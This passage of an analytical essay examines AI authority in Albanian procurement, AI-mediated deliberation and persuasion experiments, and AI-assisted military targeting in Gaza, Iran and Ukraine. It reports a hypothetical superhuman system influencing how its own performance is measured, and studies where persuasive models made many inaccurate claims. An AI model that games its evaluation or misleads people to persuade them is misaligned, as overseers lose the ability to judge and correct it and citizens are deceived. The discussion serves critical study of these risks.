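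Raz also set a limit on his thesis, which he called the independence condition. Authority is justified only over matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would refuse to let a system choose whom they marry, even if the marriages it arranged lasted longer than the ones people chose themselves. Hardly anybody has a comparable interest in choosing the ministry's printers, so routine procurement seems to meet the condition easily.

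Raz was writing mainly about individuals, but a public also has matters it should decide for itself, such as whether a town should spend its money on a hospital or a stadium, or how much weight a tender should give to price, local jobs or pollution. Until someone has settled such questions, there is no right bid for the system to find, so a score of 95 cannot be a reason to let the system settle them.

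### Obeying and being in charge

Robert Paul Wolff would reject this arrangement, as he would any in which humans hold authority. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argued that an autonomous person has a duty to take responsibility for what she does, and so must make up her own mind. He defined authority as the right to have people obey a command because it is a command, and concluded that nobody can accept it and still fully carry out that duty. A passenger on a sinking ship may sensibly do what the captain says, because people would die in the confusion otherwise, but then she is acting on her own judgement and not obeying.

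The procurement official could use the system on the same terms. If she follows it because she has studied its record, Wolff could treat its output as good advice. He would object if the law told her to follow it whatever she thought, but he would object just as much to a law that made her follow a human superior. He thought the only political arrangement compatible with autonomy was direct democracy in which everyone agrees, and his book proposed voting machines in people's homes to bring democracy closer to that ideal. His argument therefore gives Albanians no special reason to prefer a human procurement minister.

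Raz replies to Wolff that deciding whose directives to follow is itself a use of one's judgement. A walker who hires a mountain guide still governs herself, even if she follows his directions without asking why. The argument is convincing for a walk, because she chose the destination and can dismiss the guide, but it would be much less convincing if she had promised to follow him for life.

David Estlund raises a different problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. A neighbour who is a brilliant accountant may know how you should spend your salary, but you don't have to obey him. Raz can explain that example with his independence condition, because it matters that you run your own finances. But Estlund's point also holds where nobody minds who decides. If a private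 company built an excellent procurement system and emailed its choices to ministries, the ministries would have no duty to sign the contracts.

Under this objection, a parliament could still adopt the system by law. The system's accuracy would be a reason to vote for the law, but its authority would come from the vote. This is compatible with the Constitutional Court's view that a tool cannot acquire or transfer a public power merely because officials use it. Requiring a law would add little burden, though a defender of better decisions might call it a formality when 150 extra mistakes per 1,000 contracts could include a badly built hospital. Parliament would have to debate what the system may decide, which it did not do in the 25 minutes it spent in uproar in September 2025.

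Estlund also argues that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. The opposition does not accept the official results of the May 2025 election, and prosecutors suspect officials at the agency that built Diella. If the government announced that the system was right 95 per cent of the time, few of Rama's opponents would be persuaded, even if it were true. They would need a test by people both sides trusted.

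### Closed systems and closed offices

John Danaher thinks that a system can damage democracy even if it is accurate and a parliament has approved it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" to mean rule in which algorithms structure or make public decisions and limit human participation in them. He argues that the legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on whether people can take part in the process and understand it, so legitimacy falls when they cannot follow how an algorithm reaches its results, however good those results are. He doubts that governments can solve this by resisting such systems or by adding human reviewers and transparency rules, at least without giving up other things people value.

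Ordinary bureaucracy is opaque too. If Faktor.al is right about the passport gates, the two companies lost their contract through a decision that the commission announced only orally. Software could be much more open, because an auditor can run the same bids through it a thousand times, changing only a company's name, to see whether the award changes, which nobody can do with an official.

The reply works only if auditors have access to the software. A month after Diella's promotion, the government had given no details of the system's training data, its code or the people supervising it. People also leave evidence that software does not. Faktor.al reports that prosecutors used intercepted conversations to investigate members of the procurement commission. Prosecutors can also question a human suspect about why she acted.

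Danaher's claim about participation is harder to apply to procurement, because most citizens never took part in decisions such as which printers to buy. They take part by electing the people who write the rules, and companies take part by complaining. An AI procurement system could leave both intact, but it would weaken citizens' influence through elections if a choice such as giving price 60 per cent of the marks and quality 40 per cent became a setting that only technicians saw.

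### Delegation that people can take back

Parliaments already delegate important decisions to people who know more than they do. Many let a central bank set interest rates, though most citizens could not explain its models. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why this can be legitimate. The bank has a limited task, often a published inflation target, and legislators can check with economists' help whether the bank has met it. They can also question its governor, replace the governor or change the bank's mandate.

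A society can exercise collective autonomy by delegating decisions in this way, as a town does when it hires an engineer to run its waterworks. Castoriadis's autonomous society has to know that it made its institutions and can change them, but it doesn't have to make every decision itself. However, the power to take a decision back must be usable. Somebody needs the legal right to use it, enough information to know when, and people who can take over the work.

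Albania meets these conditions only in part. Voters can remove Rama, and a parliamentary majority could presumably pass a law on Diella. But the opposition could not get a court to decide whether the arrangement was lawful, and the public knows little about the system. Albania still has officials who know how to award contracts, because they have never stopped doing it.

That last condition would weaken if the system succeeded. Suppose the finished system handles every contract for ten years, and the officials who could choose the right bid 80% of the time retire. Their replacements, who have only ever approved the system's choices, would choose correctly 60% of the time. Parliament could still legally switch the system off, but it would have far more reason to keep it on, because officials would now make 400 mistakes per 1,000 contracts instead of 200.

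### When nobody can check the score

The discussion so far depends on somebody knowing how often the system is right. A ministry might try to measure this by comparing the system's choices on 100 old tenders with those of a panel of experts. If each tender had two bidders, the experts were right on 80 and the system on 95, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only about 77. A system that had learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes, would be right on only 80 but agree with them on all 100, so the ministry would buy the worse system.

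Waiting for results helps, because a ministry can then see whether a road cracked or went over budget, but it still cannot see the road that the losing bidder would have built. Rost argues that this difficulty grows with the gap in ability between a system and the people it governs. The argument concerns a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than any human institution and tries to fulfil a limited mandate. Such a system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also predict how people will measure its record, and influence the measurements. Both possibilities are problems for Raz's service conception, which otherwise seems well suited to such a case because people need only judge an authority's record, not understand its reasoning.

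Rost separates opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. In the second case, several safeguards could fail at once. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to parliament, which can replace its governor. These safeguards work separately because legislators can judge the bank's performance themselves. If they could not judge an AI system's performance, they could not assess its explanations, know which questions to ask, or tell whether to replace it. They might also keep giving it new tasks because it had apparently done well with earlier ones, and each step would be lawful.

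Rost concludes that existing theories of legitimacy and domination cannot deal with this situation. The test is severe, because a proposal fails if it misses any of six requirements, and Rost admits that existing institutions do not perfectly meet all six. People can also judge some results without understanding how they were achieved, just as a beginner can see that a chess program has won without being able to explain its moves.

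Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. This seems right, and it would suit some procurement better than others. Delays, defects and final prices are easy to record, but people may disagree about the value of a new stadium. Albania could also have officials award a random tenth of its contracts without the system, as a comparison. On the invented numbers, this would mean 15 extra mistakes in every 1,000 contracts, but the country would keep people who could do the work and have a record of whether the system was still better than they were.

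## AI in public debate: experiments on mediation and persuasion

When the residents of a town must choose between a hospital and a stadium, AI can help them find a position that most of them accept, or it can persuade them to accept one that somebody chose beforehand. Researchers have tested both uses, and the technique can be much the same. A language model writes several possible messages, a second model predicts how people will react to each, and the system sends the one with the best predicted reaction.

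### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it mostly on groups of five in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member privately writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts 16 statements that might express the group's view, and a smaller model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win.

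The members see several of the winning drafts, rank them, and criticise the one the group ranks highest. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In about two-thirds of final choices, members preferred the revised statement to the original. They also preferred revisions that took account of their criticisms to ones that ignored them, so they were not just favouring whatever they saw last.

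The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write the group's statement, with some training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI had a modest lead over these amateurs, and a professional mediator might have matched the AI.

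The researchers also measured agreement within each group by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After mediation, scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one large sample the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not become less divided, so mediation seems to do more than tell people what others think. But opinions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than whether the mediator is an AI or a person. The AI's main advantage may be that it writes a statement in seconds and could serve thousands of groups at once.

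In divided groups, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. The researchers estimated that the system gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent in its first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, members moved towards the majority's side more often than towards the minority's, so a minority can lose support even when the statement gives its views extra weight.

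In a further trial, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. The participants heard no expert evidence. The researchers also measured opinions right after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the agreement lasted.

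AI can also improve a discussion without changing anybody's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings of their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither side's policy positions changed.

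### Taiwan's online assemblies

Taiwan has used simpler tools on real policy, including Polis, a program in which people submit short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them. *Toward building deliberative digital media* explains that Polis uses machine learning to show where participants agree and disagree, and which of them form groups. In 2015 a Taiwanese consultation used it to discuss Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company formed separate groups, but people in both wanted insured rides and fair competition with taxis. The government later let app-based services operate with licensed drivers. Because Polis doesn't write any text, it cannot attribute to people things they didn't say. But it collects little information about people's reasons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, suggests that language models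 might remedy this weakness.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, held an online assembly on fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected a group of about 450 people that resembled the population. They met in small video groups on a platform from Stanford University. According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, which reports on discussions in six other countries, the platform manages the queue of speakers, nudges people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through its agenda, but does not draft the group's position.

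The Taiwanese assembly wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for losses from scams. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas. This is impressive for a one-day meeting, but a proposal that the government disliked would have been a harder test. The ministry had chosen a subject it already wanted to act on, and few voters defend scam advertisements.

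Tang and the economist Glen Weyl make the general case for such tools in *Plurality* (2024), written with many contributors. They argue that much of today's social media rewards division, and that similar computing power could help people cooperate across their differences. Siddarth and Nabben, in *What Tech Futurists Get Wrong About Human Autonomy*, likewise want developers to build AI that helps people coordinate instead of AI that replaces them, because they think meaningful independence exists only through interdependence. Another, more practical argument for such AI is that it might save time. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, public consultation helped produce fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, but the process took 20 years. If AI could shorten such work to months, far more people could help make and question their institutions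 between elections, which is what Castoriadis wanted from an autonomous society.

### Talking people round

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well AI can move people towards a position chosen in advance. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

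In this study, giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's personality. Telling the models to use facts and evidence had a much larger effect, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, much as the Habermas Machine predicts which draft people will endorse. Those predictions helped a small, freely available model increase its shift from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a capable persuader and avoid the large companies' safeguards.

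The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. It may therefore be possible to make these systems more truthful without making them much less persuasive.

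*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, first appeared June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the 2025 study had not done. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters could choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

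| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still outperformed them. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group disappeared. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write, though the test changed length and speed together, so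 it is unclear which mattered more.

In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, but in the experiment they typed to participants, which is not how most canvassers work.

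### How long it lasts, and what a paid experiment leaves out

Most of the persuasive effect faded. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the shift GPT-4o produced remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

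If a campaign got one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, and each moved as much as these participants did, average opinion in the electorate would shift by about 0.6 points immediately afterwards, and about 0.1 points of that would remain some months later. Both effects are small, but a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a close vote, when the decay would hardly matter. It might also talk to the same people repeatedly, though nobody yet knows whether that would add to the effect.

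Outside an experiment, it would be difficult to get people to talk to a political chatbot. The participants were paid, and conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a chatbot that much time without being paid. Each participant also heard from one persuader at a time, whereas voters in a real campaign hear rival claims and talk to friends they trust more than a stranger. But people who already ask an assistant about politics start the conversation themselves, so a company that slanted the assistant's answers would not need to find an audience.

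That possibility matters more for self-government than the contest with debaters does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could go to rich campaigns with access to the best systems, or to the companies that supply those systems and can decide which positions they will argue for. Equal access would not remove the suppliers' power, because a company that could tilt public debate whenever it liked would dominate citizens in Pettit's sense even if it never did so. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a wealthy lobby, but the charity would still depend on the supplier's terms.

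### When agreement is willing

A group statement that everybody endorses looks like a small case of homonomy, Angyal's term for willingly belonging to a larger whole. In two-thirds of rounds, participants told Tessler and colleagues that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written themselves. Participants who preferred the group statement may have learned from the others, or the AI may have written better than a person could in five minutes.

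People who feel convinced cannot tell from that feeling whether somebody steered them. In the 2026 experiments, participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The number of false claims a persuader made was also almost unrelated to whether participants thought it had lied.

A better question is whether anything participants said could have changed the conclusion. The persuading systems had a position to defend before the conversation began, and no objection could change it. The Habermas Machine began without a position, and its text changed in response to participants' criticisms. Persuasion can still be legitimate, as when a citizen asks an AI for the best case against her own view. She knows what she is getting and may think more clearly afterwards. Persuasion becomes steering when somebody hides its purpose from her or makes the claims impractical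 for her to check, as presenting 37 claims in fifteen minutes may well do.

Whoever controls an AI mediator can also use it to steer the outcome. Suppose a town council prefers a stadium to a hospital and controls the software that drafts a statement for 100 residents. 82 residents would approve a draft that treats both projects evenly, and 80 would approve one that describes the hospital as a long-term ambition. The council has the system put forward the second draft. Nobody has lied, and 80 residents sincerely endorse the statement, but the council chose it to suit its own preference.

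The residents could discover this only if they, or someone they trusted, could see the rejected drafts and run the process again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests showing participants what the system predicts about their preferences so that they can correct it. That would help, though it would not reveal a biased choice among drafts. Participants agree to a common position willingly if their objections could have changed it and they would still endorse it after learning how the system chose the words. The 80 residents might well stop endorsing theirs if they learned this.

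### Who controls the mediator

Choosing an AI mediator's aim is a political decision, though it can look technical. Suppose five people rate two statements out of ten. The first gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. A system that maximises average approval will choose the first, with an average of 7.4 rather than 6.8, even though one person strongly dislikes it. A system that protects the least satisfied person will choose the second. Neither rule is neutral, and most participants would never know that someone had chosen one.

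The organiser also chooses the questions. Tessler and colleagues removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This is sensible in an experiment, but the ability to remove questions would give a government serious power. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the work of ten teams that OpenAI funded to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. They found that the teams shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation that might start outside the technology industry.

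In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) consider groups with no outside authority over them, in which AI helps make and enforce the rules. In one example, an AI agent that has to save energy in a shared office would turn off the heating and lights, while the people want to be warm and see their desks. They argue that such a group needs agreed ways to admit members, settle disputes and change its own rules, and that people's consent must be legitimate, informed and revocable. They also ask whether the AI serves the members or outsiders, and warn that even democratically founded organisations tend to fall under the control of a few people.

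Revocable consent is the most useful of these ideas, but it is easier to achieve in an office than in a country. Citizens cannot leave their country as easily as a tenant who dislikes the heating agent can rent a desk elsewhere, so they need the power to replace the mediator or the body that runs it. An independent commission, like those that run elections in many countries, would be a better operator than a ministry that favours one outcome.

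Consensus can also hide conflict, especially in large groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in stages. If a fifth of the people oppose a plan and are spread evenly, every table will have two opponents. If each table's statement mainly reflects its majority, the next stage would receive 100 favourable statements, possibly with no record of the opposition. The essay argues that common ground need not mean unanimity, because a statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement would be more honest, but a system trained to win approval may instead produce vague wording that offends nobody.

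Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments also never spoke to each other. This protects shy people from louder ones and removes the pressure to please neighbours. But people who must live with a decision may need to trust one another as well as approve a text. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Angyal's idea of belonging also supports this view, because it involves a bond between members. Five strangers who have each exchanged paragraphs with a machine have hardly formed such a bond. Participants in Taiwan's video groups had a better chance of forming one.

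Even a fair and open process may change nothing, because governments rarely promise to follow the result. In France, President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". When the convention delivered 149 proposals in 2020, he immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. The convention did not use AI, and better software would not have kept the government from rejecting or weakening its proposals.

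Making such advice binding would create a different problem, since nobody elected the few hundred people who gave it. Parliament could instead require the government to publicly accept each proposal or explain its refusal within three months. Ministers would still decide, but voters would know which proposals had been rejected and why.

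## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually promise that a person will approve each one, much as a Dutch official reviewed each application the tax office's software picked out. The promise matters more in war, where nobody can appeal against a missile strike the way a parent can appeal against a wrong debt.

A targeting system gathers data such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and old intelligence files. It flags buildings, vehicles or people that seem to fit a pattern, ranks them and passes the list to military staff. They are supposed to check the evidence, weigh the likely harm to civilians, take legal advice and decide whether to attack. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain. Software that only recommends targets is called decision support.

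The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention, according to Outlook India. Its sensors detect something like heat, movement or shape, and it attacks when the readings match a target profile. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. For decades, some warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A drone that flies itself is not necessarily autonomous in this sense. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that can carry out most of an interception on their own, but only after an operator has selected an incoming drone and given the order to attack it.

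The definition depends only on who selects the target, so a system can count as decision support even if the person approving its recommendations barely looks at them.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham made that accusation against his country's army in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender searched surveillance data on Gaza's residents and rated each person by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war, officers often approved a name within seconds, mainly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system sometimes marked people with little or no connection to either group.

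The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. According to Outlook India, it says its software helps analysts cross-reference information, and that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

The two sides contradict each other about what the software did, but their accounts of human approval could both be true. An army can require an analyst to identify every target while giving the analyst only a few seconds to do it. The army has not published records of how long reviewers took or how often they rejected a name, which would do much to settle the matter.

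A hypothetical example shows why such a quick check achieves so little. If a system marks 10,000 people and is right about 95 per cent of them, it makes 500 mistakes. If 100 of those 500 are women, a reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch those 100 and approve the other 400. Someone also has to decide what score makes a person a target. A commander who wants more targets can quickly get them by lowering that threshold, without changing the software, but this also produces more mistakes.

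### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump has said he doesn't think American forces did it. Much of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to reporters.

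The building had once been part of the naval base next to it, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the base by 2015 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main intelligence database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

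The US military planned the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Its algorithms had already helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, according to a US Central Command official cited by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old military classification and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day.

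The mistake therefore passed through Maven, but nobody has shown that Maven caused it. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Air Force Times reported that other former officials blamed out-of-date data that people had compiled. The officials close to the Pentagon investigation did attribute part of the failure to AI, telling the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that identifying such problems is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

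The American version of Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. Iran told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the United States had used both Maven and Claude to prioritise targets on the day of the strike. *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (Tehran Times, 2026) shows that Iran relied on published reports, so its statement adds no independent evidence.

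Several of the failures did not depend on AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that worked to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The cuts had also stopped work on updating the Pentagon's list of places not to strike, such as schools and hospitals. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

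In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had knowingly run a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, and so rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base next door had strayed. The finding is not legally binding, and the US State Department said it gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right about the facts, blaming Maven would be a poor defence. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and an officer still has that duty even if he assumes that a program has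 already done the checking.

### How long each target gets

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials have not said how many people vetted them. The table shows roughly what Central Command's civilian-harm team could have done, at its size before and after the cuts, if commanders had asked it to review every target. It assumes that each person works 12 hours a day and that no two people review the same target.

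| Time to review 1,000 targets | Team of ten | Team of one |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 7 minutes per target | 43 seconds per target |
| Two weeks | 1 hour 41 minutes per target | 10 minutes per target |

The second row is fairer, because planners built most of the target list before the war, and other specialists and lawyers also review targets. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. The team's job included mapping where civilians were, estimating how many people might be present and working out less dangerous ways to attack, and ten minutes is too short to do all of that.

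More time helps reviewers only if they can look at evidence that the system did not use. In Minab, even ten minutes might have been enough to save the children, because a commercially available satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. A reviewer who opened that image would have had good reason to stop the strike. A reviewer who instead spent an hour rereading a file that listed the building as a military site would probably have approved it.

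Software that speeds up target selection also puts pressure on the people who review the targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If lawyers and civilian-harm specialists still need an hour per target, commanders can wait for them, hire more of them or ask them to work faster. The Pentagon had chosen to employ fewer civilian-harm specialists just as its software could give them more targets to review.

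### Trusting the system too much

The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence seem to have shown automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

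If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers by giving them confidence in a system before they understand how it fails. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft harmed no one. Another study, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found no extra trust in algorithms among Dutch civil servants.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis, a naval system that can also attack aircraft automatically. They argued that the Army had encouraged its crews to trust the system, while the Navy trained crews to take a more active role in decisions. A comparison of two services cannot isolate the effect of training,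 but it suggests that an armed force can reduce automation bias without giving up automation.

### The drone over Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that an operator had sent it towards the station and that its software had then chosen what to hit. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays the investigation, gives their reasons. The drone had a camera but no antenna through which an operator could control it. It was flying with about five others, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer that held images of the terrain for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise.

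The intended target was probably the station's propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there, according to The Insider.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. All the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. New York Times reporters examined and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones with the computers inside, but their article does not show the drone that killed the three people.

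If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone barely fits the Red Cross definition. Both sides already use software at scale to keep a drone locked on a target that an operator has chosen. Here the operator apparently chose the petrol station, and the software chose which part of it to hit. A person had already decided to send explosives to a place where civilians buy fuel. The same software would determine much more of the targeting if an operator set it to search a whole district for propane tanks, which the reported hardware wouldn't rule out. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine is also testing systems that select targets independently, though nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

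### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that can mean anything from signing an approval to operating the weapon by hand. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, if a commander wants to spare civilians, the weapon must behave differently when civilians are present. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for its effects.

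They use "system" to mean the people and procedures as well as the machine. Having a person approve each shot is not necessary to meet either condition, and may not be enough to meet either.

If the officers' account of Lavender is correct, tracking was very weak. The software responded to a person's resemblance to a militant. Only the reviewer could have noticed that the person was, say, a relative using a militant's old phone, and a reviewer with a few seconds would rarely do so. Tracing may not have failed, though, because commanders who knew that the system made mistakes and still allowed such brief checks understood enough to be held responsible for the results. If the army is right that analysts verify each target independently, the arrangement could meet both conditions.

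Tracking failed completely in Minab. The US military has a policy against attacking schools, and one of its analysts had recorded changes to the building, but neither affected the decision. Tracing is harder to judge. A three-star commander usually approves such a target, so someone probably signed off on it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understood the system, and staff who thought Maven would detect old intelligence did not understand it. The reason for attacking the building is also disputed. One source told the Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory, while the UN mission said intelligence had placed a senior Iranian commander there.

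The drone in Zaporizhzhia also did badly on tracking, because nothing reported about its software would have made it turn away from a student standing near the tanks. It may do better on tracing than the strike in Minab. Whoever programmed the flight chose a petrol station in a city, and whoever trained the software apparently taught it to recognise propane tanks, so they could hardly have been surprised that civilians died. The drone may therefore have the clearest line of responsibility even though it left the least to a human in its last moments, while the Minab strike has one of the least clear despite involving the most people. A rule that only requires a person in the loop would misjudge both cases.

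### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually behave better in battle than people do. He reasoned that a robot would not kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do, and that it could hold its fire until a target was confirmed because it would not need to protect itself. Arkin proposed giving such robots a component that would block any attack that broke the rules of war.

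Much in the history of war supports this argument. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, in the middle of a gun battle, reported that it was descending towards them.
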